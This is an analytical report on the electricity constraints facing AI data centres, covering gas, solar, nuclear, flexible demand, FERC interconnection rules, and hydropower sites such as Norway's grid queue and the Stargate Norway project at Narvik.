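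Running a data centre permanently without a grid connection is harder than opening it without one. The site needs spare turbines to cover breakdowns and maintenance, and it depends on a single fuel supply. Astrid Atkinson, who worked on reliability at Google and now runs the grid-software company Camus, told Roberts that utilities say there is no such thing as a fully off-grid data centre. Jenkins cited a count of 85 GW of planned American gas plants, a growing share of them on-site, but doubted that many of the on-site projects would go as their developers intend.

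### Solar power, batteries and fission

Developers can build solar plants quickly, and they added a record 30 GW in the United States in 2024. But a data centre also needs power at night. The capacity factor of solar panels, which is their average output divided by their maximum output, is around 25% in a sunny place, so a site that draws a constant 1 GW would need about 4 GW of panels. It would also need 14 GWh of batteries to get through a 14-hour winter night, and today's battery systems typically discharge within a few hours. Cloudy weeks would require more panels or a backup supply.

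In late 2024, a team that included researchers from Stripe, Anthropic and Tesla estimated that a large off-grid solar site could be running in about two years. Their report, as quoted by the forum user Shadow@lemmy.ca, allows one to two years for land and permits and another one to two for construction. The total is two to four years, so the two-year estimate holds only if both stages take about the minimum time.

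Most data-centre companies use solar power through the grid. They sign power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy electricity from a particular plant or owner. When the sun is down, they rely on gas or the wider grid. Meta planned 1.5 GW of solar power alongside new gas plants for its Louisiana site. Power purchase agreements pay for new generation but do not shorten a data centre's wait for a grid connection.

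Nuclear fission provides firm power, but little new capacity will be available before 2030. The quickest way to add capacity is to restart closed reactors. CSIS listed three candidates with a combined 2.2 GW, including the 835 MW unit at Three Mile Island, which should reopen in 2028 under a contract with Microsoft. Owners have dismantled too much of the other closed reactors to restart them. Upgrades to running reactors could add about 3 GW, bringing the total to roughly 5 GW, enough for two sites the size of Fairwater Wisconsin. Several companies aim to finish their first small reactors around 2030, but CSIS doesn't expect new designs to contribute significantly until the mid-2030s.

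A data-centre company can also buy the output of a reactor that is already running. This may supply the company sooner, but other customers in the region then need another source of electricity, so the regional shortage remains.

### Flexible demand

Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. A data centre able to cut its consumption in the peak hours could use this spare capacity for the rest of the year, without waiting for new plants or lines.

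Norris and colleagues, at Duke University, estimated how much room such flexibility would create. They examined 22 grid areas that serve 95% of the country's peak demand. Suppose that planners in one area have prepared for a peak of 100 GW, and a new 10 GW load arrives. When other customers use 85 GW, the new load can run at full power. When they use 94 GW, it must give up 4 GW. If D is other customers' demand in a given hour, L the new load and C the peak that planners have prepared for in that season, then:

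**share of annual use given up = sum over all hours of max(0, D + L − C) ÷ (8,760 × L)**

For each area, the researchers found the largest L that kept this share within a chosen limit.

| Share of annual use given up | Room for new load, all areas | Room in PJM | Equivalent time at zero power per year | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 13.3 GW | 22 hours | 1.7 hours |
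| 0.5% | 98 GW | 17.8 GW | 44 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 23.6 GW | 88 hours | 2.5 hours |

In nearly 90% of the affected hours, the new load would keep at least half its power. The cuts would therefore be shallower than a complete shutdown and spread over more hours than the table's fourth column suggests.

The estimate leaves out transmission limits and the time power plants need to start up or change output. It assumes that the new load is constant, but real data centres' demand varies. Norris and colleagues caution that the country would still need new plants and lines. The room for new load may also not be where companies want to build. PJM expects data centres to add 30 GW to its peak demand between 2024 and 2030, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Cuts of 0.25% would make room for less than half of that, and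 even cuts of 1% would fall about 6 GW short.

Camus, Jenkins's group at Princeton and the modelling firm encoord simulated a 500 MW data centre at each of six possible sites on a utility's real network. Two sites had essentially no constraints. At the other four, the data centre would have to cut its grid use for a total of 7, 11, 13 or 35 hours a year. The longest cut lasted five hours at three of those sites, which is short enough for batteries, and 16 hours at the fourth. The study is encouraging evidence that transmission limits need not rule out flexible connections, but it covers only one utility's network, and Camus sells software for managing flexible demand.

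Losing a small share of its computing hours to power cuts costs an AI data centre far less than waiting for power, despite the common objection that AI chips are too expensive to leave idle. In Epoch AI's model, a 1 GW site costs $8.5 billion a year, so losing 0.25% of its annual output wastes about $21 million. Leaving the finished site without power for one month wastes about $660 million, about as much as 30 years of those cuts. Interruptions can cost more than the lost hours if a training run has to restart or paying customers lose service.

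Batteries avoid the interruption, but their cost depends heavily on the longest event they must cover. At an illustrative $100 per kWh, batteries to cover 1 GW would cost $170 million for 1.7 hours and $1.6 billion for 16 hours. In the six-site study, a couple of sites needed a gas plant or a very large set of batteries. Atkinson said batteries would cost another billion dollars or two. At Epoch's general price, a 500 MW site costs about $16 billion, so this would add 6–13%. Atkinson argued that a faster connection would still more than repay the extra cost.

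Some operators could move computing work to another region when the local grid is under stress. According to the University of Chicago, a paper by graduate student Chris Dunlap covers 200 hours when the Northern Illinois grid was under stress. In 198 of them, at least one other American grid region in the study was operating normally. Dunlap estimates that data centres used mainly for inference could make about 40% of their demand flexible by moving some work and slowing some down. But moving work requires spare chips at the other site, and companies rarely want to buy chips for occasional use.

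### Federal rules on connecting large users

Flexible demand speeds up a connection only if the grid's rules take it into account. Most American rules date from when planners assumed that every customer needed full power at all times. In October 2025, the energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider standard rules for large users.

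FERC had not imposed a single standard by late 2026. On 18 June, it ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, which do not include ERCOT, to justify their existing rules or propose changes. FERC asked for faster studies, ways to study a large user together with a nearby power plant, protection for other customers against upgrade costs, and new services for users who can reduce their demand. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, a law firm's summary, notes that the orders did not themselves change any grid operator's terms.

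FERC is using SPP as its model, because SPP had already introduced two such services. One speeds up the study of a power plant that will serve only a particular large user no more than two substations away. The other lets a large user connect before the necessary plants and upgrades are ready, provided SPP can interrupt its supply. The user can keep this conditional service for up to seven years while it arranges firm service.

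SPP also requires large users to allow remote disconnection from the grid and normally limits changes in their demand to 20 MW per minute. At that rate, a 1 GW data centre would need 50 minutes to go from full power to zero. If a training job stops suddenly, the data centre will need batteries or substitute work for its chips to stay within the limit.

PJM has had more difficulty. It proposed to cut supply to large users who had not arranged matching new generation, but in October FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A FERC commissioner had warned in June that the agency would dictate solutions if grid operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

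Grid operators originally had until 17 August to respond but could request up to 90 more days, according to NASUCA (2026), an association of state consumer advocates. Major operators filed their proposals on 16 November. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM now wants to study large users and power plants together in a single one-year review. MISO, which operates a grid from Minnesota to Louisiana, had also planned to study new users and their power plants in parallel, as Climate Solutions Law (2026) describes. Other parties had 30 days to respond to the proposals, so the rules were still unsettled in early December.

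A one-year review would be much shorter than the 34 months that the median power plant needed to reach an agreement in 2023, but it would not speed up transformer deliveries or line construction. FERC also wants to protect agreements that developers have already made or nearly completed, so the reforms will mainly help sites that companies have yet to plan.

### Electricity bills and local opposition

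FERC's concern with costs reflects a dispute about who pays to expand the grid. In PJM, electricity suppliers pay power plants to be available at peak times. These payments rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion a year in the 2025 auction. Power for Tomorrow, an advocacy group, says PJM still fell 6.6 GW short in its latest auction as of June 2026.

The effect of data centres on household bills is less clear. Wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% between early 2025 and early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres. Some analysts instead blame demand forecasts by PJM, the region's grid operator, and prices in Texas rose much less despite heavy data-centre construction. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that growth in a state's electricity demand was associated with lower average retail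 prices. When a grid has spare capacity, new customers can share its fixed costs, but they raise costs once the utility has to expand it.

People have also opposed on-site turbines because of their pollution. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's data centre after the company installed its turbines. xAI argued that pollution rules did not cover generators on trucks, a position the Environmental Protection Agency has rejected. In February 2026, people at a public meeting in Mississippi strongly opposed the company's request for more than 20 permanent turbines.

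This resistance has not stopped the largest projects. Colossus 2, also in the Memphis area, is one of the world's largest AI sites. But some communities have suspended data-centre construction, and a headline in the newsletter Faster, Please! reports lawsuits claiming that such moratoria are unconstitutional. A moratorium can delay a project more than a high electricity price can, because the developer cannot pay to avoid it.

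### Is electricity the main bottleneck?

CSIS calls electricity the most acute limit on American computing capacity and says large cloud companies cannot power all the chips they already own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said "every data center in the future will be power-limited". Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would build larger training clusters if it could get the energy, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar argument to Congress. Anthropic has estimated that American AI will need at least 50 GW by 2028 and says the energy system is not equipped for such rapid growth. These companies know their own plans best, but they also benefit if governments speed up permits and grid connections.

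*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Epoch AI, December 2025) argues instead that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, because electricity is a small share of a data centre's cost and buyers can therefore pay more to get power sooner. Ostrovsky adds that American generation stagnated because demand did, citing real electricity prices that stayed roughly flat from the early 2000s. That price series ends in 2024, before the sharp increases in PJM.

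CSIS and Epoch both cite xAI's turbines in Memphis. CSIS uses them to show how scarce grid power is, since xAI accepted much higher running costs to avoid the wait. Epoch sees a rich company getting around that scarcity. The two readings are compatible, because a long queue for the grid limits computation only if the alternatives are also slow or too expensive.

Construction times support Epoch's view for the largest projects. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies could build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that times across the sites Epoch tracks range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Some of these times were projections when Epoch published them, but Colossus 2 has since come close to a gigawatt in under two years. However, the sample includes only sites that companies had already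 started building, so it leaves out projects that developers abandoned or never began because they could not get power.

NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation, and blames shortages of electrical equipment. Construction spending was still running at nearly four times the previous year's pace, so the shortages have evidently not stopped the industry's growth.

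Epoch's argument is weaker for the industry as a whole than for any single company. One buyer can pay more to get turbines ahead of its competitors, but the total supply grows only as manufacturers expand. CSIS cites forecasts that more than 80 GW of data-centre capacity could open in the United States by 2030. It estimates that new gas plants will add between 30 GW and just over 70 GW over the same period. If 78% of that capacity counts as firm, the rate PJM uses, those plants would provide about 23–55 GW of firm power. That leaves a gap of at least 25 GW, which batteries, restarted reactors and delayed coal-plant closures could partly fill.

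Flexible demand could in theory cover the rest, since the Duke estimate of 76 GW exceeds even the largest estimate of this gap. This would require utilities to offer interruptible connections and data-centre companies to accept them. In March 2026, Atkinson said that developers were still building data centres only with connections for their full peak demand.

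## What a hydroelectric site offers

Governments and utilities dammed rivers in some regions long before AI companies needed the power, so those regions already have large power plants and high-capacity transmission lines. A data centre near a dam can sometimes use these instead of waiting for new ones. The power available depends on the river, and a dam's maximum output is usually well above what it can supply all year.

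### From falling water to steady power

In a hydroelectric plant, water falls through a turbine, which spins a generator. The electrical output depends on how much water passes each second and how far it falls:

**power = efficiency × water density × gravity × flow × height**

A hydroelectric site's power output depends partly on the height the water falls, which engineers call the head. UL Renewables' *How HOMER Calculates the Hydro Power Output* gives the formula used in the company's energy-modelling software. *Hydroelectric Resource Potential*, a page from the Hong Kong government's EMSD, distinguishes the full vertical drop from the smaller head that remains after friction, and the smaller figure determines the output.

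Plants convert more than 90% of the water's energy into electricity, according to the International Hydropower Association's *2026 World Hydropower Outlook* (2026). Suppose 1,000 cubic metres of water a second fall 100 metres at 90% efficiency. A cubic metre of water has a mass of 1,000 kg and gravity is 9.81 metres per second squared, so:

0.9 × 1,000 × 9.81 × 1,000 × 100 = 883 million watts, or 883 MW

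Flow and height matter equally. A mountain stream of 200 cubic metres a second falling 500 metres would produce the same power.

Few plants run at their maximum all year, because rivers shrink in dry seasons and operators often save water for the hours when electricity is most valuable. The association counts 1,269 GW of conventional hydropower worldwide and 4,495 TWh of generation in 2025. At full output all year, those plants would have generated about 11,100 TWh, so their capacity factor was roughly 40%. At that rate, the 883 MW plant would average 353 MW.

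The table uses the same 40% for two large plants and the expected annual generation for a third, the John Horgan plant (formerly Site C). The last column assumes a PUE of 1.2 and a data centre that takes the plant's entire output.

| Plant | Maximum output | Average output | IT power it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 883 MW | 353 MW | 294 MW |
| John Horgan, British Columbia | 1,100 MW | 582 MW | 485 MW |
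| Bakun, Malaysia | 2,520 MW | about 1,000 MW | about 840 MW |
| Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam | 5,000 MW | about 2,000 MW | about 1,670 MW |

New Carlisle's computers alone can use more power than Bakun could support on these assumptions, although Bakun is one of the largest hydropower plants in Southeast Asia.

A plant can supply its average output as a steady load only if it can store water from wet months for dry ones. Each cubic metre of water that falls 100 metres yields about 0.25 kWh. The plant in the example would need 3.5 billion cubic metres of stored water to supply 353 MW through 100 days without inflow. Batteries holding the same energy would cost about $85 billion at $100 per kWh.

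### Which plants give firm power

The US Department of Energy distinguishes three types of hydropower plant. The most common type uses a dam to store river water in a reservoir and releases it as needed. A run-of-river plant channels part of a river through a turbine and may not need a dam. A pumped-storage plant uses electricity to pump water uphill when demand is low and generates electricity when the water comes back down.

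Reservoir plants are the best source of firm power. The IEA's *Hydropower is the forgotten giant of low-carbon electricity* estimates that the world's conventional reservoirs can hold 1,500 TWh, which is about 170 times as much as pumped storage and equal to four months of the world's hydropower generation in 2025. But the storage is unevenly distributed, and a plant's firm output is limited to what its own reservoir and river can sustain through a dry year.

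Run-of-river plants store little or no energy, so their output rises and falls with the river, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Science 101*. Their firm output is what they can maintain at the lowest flow. A reservoir upstream can steady the flow, but the plant then depends on when someone else releases the water. On the middle Columbia River in Washington State, two federal agencies and five local public bodies run a chain of seven dams. The operator of the last two must work with whatever water the others release, according to International Water Power's *Mid-Columbia hydropower coordination could increase generation and revenues, modelling finds* (2026).

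Pumped storage uses more electricity than it returns, so it can make other plants' power more reliable but cannot replace their generation. An American industry group argues that it could back up data centres as older plants close. International Water Power's *Can pumped storage help meet AI’s growing power demands?* (2026) reports that the group counts more than 60 GW of proposed American projects. These are still in the licensing process and would need surplus electricity from elsewhere to fill their reservoirs.

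### Cheap power or early power

Low prices are the most familiar reason to build near a dam. The Narvik site, with 92 MW of IT power, would draw 110 MW and use 967 million kWh a year at full load. Epoch AI reports prices there of 4 to 5 cents per kWh, which would save $48–58 million a year compared with paying 10 cents. Actual savings would probably be smaller, because 10 cents is the upper end of Epoch's range for other parts of Europe and data centres rarely run at full load.

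If the equipment is installed but has no electricity, each month of delay wastes about as much money as cheap power saves in a year. The site's $3.5 billion capital cost, spread evenly over five years without interest, comes to $58 million a month.

A developer that expects a delay can postpone buying servers, which makes waiting much cheaper. Under Epoch's general cost split, buildings, land and electrical works account for about $1.1 billion of Narvik's cost. At 13% a year, the rate in Epoch's cost model, waiting would then cost $12 million a month.

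| What stands idle | Capital cost per month of delay | Delay that cancels five years of savings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole site, including servers | $58 million | 4–5 months |
| Buildings, land and electrical works only | $12 million | 20–24 months |

The longer break-even time leaves out what the company could have earned or learned with the computers. For a frontier developer, 20 months is longer than a training run can usefully last, and a competitor could release several models in that time.

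Getting power early is therefore a better reason to choose a hydropower site than getting it at a low price. Price can be a reason to choose between two sites that would open within a few months of each other, but it rarely justifies a long wait.

Being near a dam does not guarantee that a site will open early. Epoch's satellite images show land clearing at Narvik by July 2023, but construction of the first building did not begin until August 2025. Epoch expects two buildings to be fully operational by the end of 2026, about three and a half years after clearing began. That is near the slow end for the large sites Epoch tracks, although the two-year gap before construction may have been unrelated to electricity.

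### From aluminium to data centres on the Columbia

Aluminium smelters moved to dams decades before data centres did, because extracting the metal from ore takes a lot of electricity. According to the Oregon History Project, wartime aluminium plants were by far the largest industry to result from Bonneville Dam, on the Columbia River. The smelters along the river supplied aluminium to the aircraft maker Boeing in Seattle.

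In 2006, Google opened a data centre at The Dalles, Oregon, across the street from a former aluminium plant. The data centre cost about $600 million and was the company's first dedicated site outside Silicon Valley, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Google The Dalles Data Center, Oregon*. Markoff and Hansell's New York Times article *Hiding in Plain Sight, Google Seeks an Expansion of Power* described a computing centre as big as two football fields, with cooling plants four storeys high. They wrote that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were competing along this part of the Columbia River, which offered cheap electricity and good data networks (quoted in sesomedia's *the googleplex*, 2006).

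Old industrial sites can also save a developer time. Smelters and paper mills need a lot of steady power, so a closed one may leave behind power lines and a substation suited to a data centre. In Wisconsin, a data-centre developer and a hydropower utility are planning a 20 MW AI facility beside existing generation. The International Hydropower Association says using the existing lines will cut costs and let the facility open sooner.

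That project is about a fiftieth the size of New Carlisle, and the association promotes hydropower, so it is weak evidence for what a gigawatt site could achieve. An old connection is also useful only if the electricity is still available. After a factory closes, the utility may sell the factory's power to other customers, and a new data centre would then need new generation even if the lines were ready.

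Reusing an old factory site can also require new water infrastructure. In its *Data Center Water Profile* (2023), Google said it was planning a third campus at The Dalles on the contaminated site of a former smelter. The redevelopment included new wells, pipes and pumps.

### Emissions and cold air

Hydropower burns no fuel, and the IEA reports that its lifetime greenhouse-gas emissions are among the lowest of any power source. Reservoirs can still emit methane and carbon dioxide, partly from plant matter that decays under water. These emissions vary widely between sites, so a buyer that wants low-carbon power needs figures for the particular reservoir.

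Buying power from an existing dam also does not necessarily reduce total emissions. If the dam's other customers have to switch to gas or coal, the data centre reports lower emissions but the region's emissions may rise. AQ Compute, which develops data centres in Norway, told Data Center Dynamics that its parent company would add 10 MW of new renewable power for every 10 MW its data centres used. This addresses the problem if the new plants would not have been built anyway.

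Cold outdoor air can reduce the electricity needed for cooling. At AQ Compute's 6 MW site in Hønefoss, near Oslo and three hydropower dams, heat exchangers on the backs of the racks transfer heat to water. The main customer's halls need no mechanical air conditioning because outdoor air can provide any extra cooling. The company planned to sell the waste heat to a local heating network, where heat pumps could raise its temperature if necessary.

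The savings from a cold climate are modest. If cold air lowered the PUE at a site like Narvik from 1.2 to 1.1, the site would save about 81 million kWh a year at full load, worth roughly $4 million at local prices. If the grid connection were fixed at 110 MW, the extra computing would be worth more than these savings, since the site could support 100 MW of IT power instead of 92 MW, or 9% more. But Google's sites already average slightly less than 1.1, so an efficient operator has little left to gain. Hydropower also attracts data centres to warmer countries, such as Brazil and Paraguay.

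### Drought

A reservoir can keep a hydroelectric plant running through a dry season, but a long drought can use up the stored water. World hydropower output fell in 2025 even though operators added capacity, and the International Hydropower Association attributes the drop to water conditions.

Several regions had shortages in 2026. Serbia's largest hydropower plant, Đerdap 1 on the Danube, was running at 20% of capacity in August, according to Krstić's *Elektrane na Dunavu usporavaju, temperatura raste*. *Europe’s drought is draining hydropower in the Alpine region* (Euronews, 2026) reported that drought was also reducing Alpine hydropower that month. At 20% of capacity, the plant in the worked example would produce 177 MW, half its average output.

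The drop in Asia was much larger. In June, hydropower output across the region's main markets fell by about 13 GW on average, as Das (2026) reported in *Asian hydropower output fell in June 2026*. India and Vietnam accounted for more than 80% of the fall, and power companies burned more coal and imported gas to compensate. By the IEA's figures, the fall equalled nearly three-quarters of the average power the world's AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

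Dry weather affects many dams at once, so spare turbines at a neighbouring plant may not help. A utility needs other kinds of generation, or imports from somewhere with more rain. Even Hydro-Québec, which runs one of the world's major hydropower systems, may need imports within three years, according to The Energy Mix's *Quebec May Face Energy Shortages, Need Electricity Imports from U.S., Other Provinces* (2026).

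A customer may keep its supply during a drought while someone else pays for the shortfall. International Water Power's *Drought drives Manitoba Hydro loss* (2026) reports that Manitoba Hydro, a Canadian utility, lost C$446 million in the year to March 2026, when severe drought reduced its generation. A utility can later recover such a loss through higher prices, so a data centre that signs a long contract needs to know who bears the cost of a dry year.

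Flexible demand can help a data centre connect to a crowded grid, but it is poorly suited to drought. Batteries can cover a few hours of reduced supply but not a dry season. Running the 1 GW site in Epoch's cost model at half power for three months would waste about $1.1 billion.

### Size, distance and construction time

At a capacity factor of 40%, supplying a steady gigawatt requires about 2.5 GW of hydropower capacity. Fairwater Wisconsin would need about 2.7 GW of steady power including cooling, which would require nearly 7 GW of capacity, more than the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam's maximum output. Very few plants are this large, and most of them already serve other customers. A gigawatt data centre will therefore usually depend on a regional network of dams and other power plants.

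Many of the best rivers for hydropower are far from cities. The cost of long transmission lines has held back new dams, and the hydropower association suggests that data centres could avoid some of it by moving closer to the plants. A remote data centre needs fibre-optic cables and workers willing to live nearby. The Columbia sites had good data networks in 2006, but an isolated dam may not. Distance from users also adds network delay, which matters less for training models than for replying to users quickly.

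Building a new dam takes too long to relieve an electricity shortage this decade unless the project is already well advanced. The IEA lists long permitting processes, costly environmental assessments and local opposition among the obstacles. The hydropower association praises India for completing a 1.3 GW pumped-storage plant in 48 months, but companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. AI companies that need power soon therefore have to rely mainly on existing hydropower plants. In 2021 the IEA put the average age of those in North America at nearly 50 years.

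### Rivers and the people who live by them

Producing cheap electricity at The Dalles destroyed a Native fishery at Celilo Falls, upstream of the town, where people had lived and fished for at least 11,000 years. In March 1957, the reservoir behind the new Dalles Dam covered the falls in four and a half hours. *Data Centers Are the New Dams* (Pattiz, 2026) describes families fishing from more than 450 wooden platforms before the flood. The federal government had guaranteed their fishing rights by treaty, and it paid four tribes compensation for the flooded sites.

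Other dams displaced whole communities. About 15,600 people live around Bakun in 15 longhouse communities resettled for the dam. The International Hydropower Association describes education, infrastructure and business programmes for them in a sponsored case study. These programmes may improve residents' lives, but don't restore the land and river that residents lost.

Dams also block migrating fish and change the flow that river life depends on. Rules that protect fish can limit how operators run a plant, making it less able to follow a data centre's demand. For example, salmon spawn in the Columbia's longest free-flowing stretch, below Priest Rapids, the last dam in the middle Columbia chain, and the dam's operator must consider them when it releases water.

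A data centre that buys power from an old dam floods no more land, although its demand can strengthen the case for building new dams. The data centre may also compete with local people for water. Google uses about a million gallons a day at The Dalles, and the city's 2024 water plan projects at least that much for an unnamed industrial user, according to OPB's *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026). A million gallons a day is about 0.04 cubic metres a second, which is tiny beside the Columbia but matters more in the Hood River Basin, where the city wants to take more water.

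## How much hydropower AI companies can obtain

The world's conventional hydropower plants generated an average of 513 GW in 2025, about 28 times what AI-focused data centres used. Nearly all of that power already had users, because a grid has to consume power as plants generate it. An AI company that wants hydropower must therefore find a new plant or a region with a surplus, or take over power that someone else already buys.

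### Output and additions by country

Developers opened 16 GW of conventional hydropower in 2025, according to the International Hydropower Association. If the new plants run at the 40% capacity factor of the world's existing plants, they will generate about 6.5 GW on average. The average power use of AI-focused data centres grew by about 6 GW in the same year, so this growth alone could have used nearly all the new hydropower.

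More than half of the new capacity is in China and Ethiopia. Canada, the United States, Norway and Sweden together added only 1.1 GW, which will generate about 0.5 GW on average.

| Country | Conventional capacity | Average output in 2025 | Capacity added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 380 GW | 167 GW | 4.7 GW |
| Canada | 85 GW | 39 GW | 0.7 GW |
| United States | 80 GW | 28 GW | 0.2 GW |
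| Norway | 33 GW | 17 GW | 0.1 GW |
| Sweden | 16 GW | 7.8 GW | 0.1 GW |
| Paraguay | 8.8 GW | 4.8 GW | none |
| Iceland | 2.3 GW | 1.5 GW | none |
| World | 1,269 GW | 513 GW | 16 GW |

Construction under way will not change this pattern by 2030. Developers are building 160 GW of conventional hydropower, about two-thirds of it in East Asia and the Pacific, mostly in China. North and Central America have 6.8 GW at all stages of planning, with only about a tenth of it under construction. How much hydropower AI companies get in North America and the Nordic countries will depend mainly on how governments and utilities divide the existing supply.

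### Norway's queue

Norway's dams generated 145 TWh in 2025. The country uses roughly 140 TWh a year, judging by the comparisons in *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet* (Viseth, 2026). Wind farms add to the surplus, but data-centre developers want much more electricity than the surplus provides.

Developers apply for capacity to Statnett, which runs the national transmission grid. Statnett can reserve capacity for a project years before the developer connects it. Tveitdal (2026), in *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre*, gives Statnett's figures for data centres in November 2026:

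| Stage | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Connected and running | 800 MW |
| Reserved | 4,200 MW |
| Formal applications in the queue | 9,100 MW |
| Informal requests | 18,000 MW |

These add up to 32,100 MW, while Norway's record electricity demand is about 25,000 MW. By June, Google, Bulk Infrastructure (a Norwegian developer) and Nscale (a London-based company that rents out AI chips) were seeking a combined 4,360 MW. Viseth did not think it realistic that Nscale would get all of the 1,800 MW it sought.

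The largest projects include sites that do more than AI work:

| Site | Company | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Narvik (Kvandal) | Nscale | 230 MW planned |
| Skien | Google | 240 MW in the first phase |
| Hamar | TikTok | 150 MW |
| Hemnes | Nscale | up to 1,000 MW requested |
| Bjerkreim | Nscale has an option to buy | 360 MW in the queue |

The Hemnes site would use about 6.9 TWh a year, by Viseth's estimate, or nearly 5% of the output of all Norway's dams.

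On 9 November 2026, Statnett stopped making new reservations of grid capacity for data centres. The pause will last until 1 August 2027 at the latest, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026). The stated reason is that large data centres can make the grid harder to keep stable by changing their demand quickly.

The pause also affects developers who already have reservations, because Statnett has stopped processing new applications for a technical approval they need before connecting. *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* (Sævold, 2026) reports that only six of the 24 reservations due before 1 August can go ahead as normal. The energy minister told parliament that up to 900 MW could still connect during the pause (Teige, 2026, *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans*), but New Carlisle alone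 needs more than that when cooling is included.

### Who should get Norwegian power

Norway's government wants to favour data centres that are useful to society, and in November it announced that it aimed to introduce a licensing scheme (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge*, 2026). The digitalisation minister said that a centre running health records or tax services would clearly qualify and one mining cryptocurrency would not, but that the line was hard to draw. The government plans to present its definition of a useful data centre in autumn 2027. A site that trains AI models for a foreign company falls in between, so its developer cannot yet know whether it will get a licence.

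The industry's main objection is that the queue exaggerates demand. The head of the trade association Norsk Datasenterindustri points out that joining is free (Valle (2026), in *Datasenterindustrien om strømkøen*). Valle also cites a report estimating that already reserved capacity could cover most of the industry's growth. An executive at NHO, Norway's main employers' federation, argues that a queue fee and stricter tests of whether projects are ready could clear the queue within months, without waiting years for licensing (Strandskog (2026), in *Datasenterkøen kan ryddes allerede nå*).

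DNV, a Norwegian certification and analysis company, supports the view that most requests are speculative. It expects that over the next ten years developers will complete only about 12% of the projects that have asked for grid access. If they completed the same share of the 13,300 MW that is reserved or formally queued, they would add about 1,600 MW to the 800 MW already running. At an average load of 70%, Norway's data centres would then use about 15 TWh a year. DNV itself forecasts 13 TWh in 2035, about 8 TWh more than the present 800 MW would use at the same load.

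Even that growth could raise electricity prices. In a study for the government, the consultancy Menon Economics calculated that more data-centre demand could add 5–11 øre (roughly 0.5–1.2 US cents) per kWh to the wholesale price in 2035. The calculation holds generation fixed, so new wind farms or dams would reduce the effect. But opponents of wind power fear that data centres will lead to more wind farms.

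On 3 December, five parties with a majority in parliament agreed on stricter rules, which parliament was due to debate on 11 December. Grid companies would regularly remove unrealistic projects from the queue. The government would study a fee on large unused reservations, which developers would lose if they abandoned a project. It would also study whether data centres should have to build or pay for new generation, or free up power that other customers use, and aim to introduce such a rule in 2027.

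Microsoft supports a deposit that developers forfeit if they miss agreed deadlines. A deposit would suit a company with money and projects close to construction. Microsoft and Bulk both oppose the generation requirement, because new plants could take so long to build that the rule would in practice stop new data centres. Statkraft, the state-owned power company, thinks long-term contracts with data centres could pay for new plants. It also says sites that can cut their demand when the grid is strained could connect sooner.

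The left-wing party Rødt goes further and wants to stop allocating power to new data centres until the new rules are in force, with exceptions for essential public services. It also wants parliament to decide on every project of 25 MW or more. In November the Centre Party and the Christian Democrats joined Rødt in proposing a temporary halt, although both also back the December agreement.

Local governments have mixed incentives to accept data centres. The research foundation Fafo found that two of the largest sites it studied each supported between 80 and 220 full-time jobs once operating, and that large sites provided the fewest jobs per megawatt. But refusing a data centre may not keep grid capacity available for an employer that would create more jobs. A politician in Hamar told Viseth that the TikTok centre would otherwise have gone to a nearby town and used the same grid.

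### What happened to Stargate Norway

In July 2025, OpenAI announced a data centre near Narvik as part of its Stargate programme. *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes a plan to build 230 MW of capacity, with an ambition to add 290 MW, and to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale would build the site and expected to own it jointly with the Norwegian industrial group Aker. OpenAI described itself as an initial customer.

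OpenAI never signed a contract for the capacity. Microsoft agreed to rent it instead, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). In April 2026 Microsoft ordered access to 30,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment at the site. The new chips will be available from 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*.

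That explains why Epoch AI lists Nscale as the likely owner of the chips and Microsoft as the likely user. Some Norwegian coverage, including Fenstad's *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (2026), still names OpenAI as the customer. Bloomberg's account is more convincing because it reports Nscale's statement about the Microsoft deal and describes how the talks with OpenAI ended.

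The site is also behind OpenAI's original schedule. Epoch concluded from July 2026 satellite images that no building was operating. It expected 92 MW of IT power by the end of the year, which is less than half of the planned 230 MW even with cooling added. That forecast may be optimistic, because Fenstad reports that the building contractor has contracts for three buildings totalling 100 MW and plans to finish them in 2027. These may not be the three buildings Epoch observed, however.

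Microsoft has been less committed to Nscale elsewhere. *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew as the main customer of Nscale's first British data centre after a lack of electricity delayed the project. Microsoft also declined an option to more than double its contract in Texas. If the Narvik site opens late, it may also lose a customer despite its cheap power.

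### Quebec and British Columbia

In both Canadian provinces, a publicly owned utility supplies most of the electricity, and the provincial government limits how much of it large new users can have.

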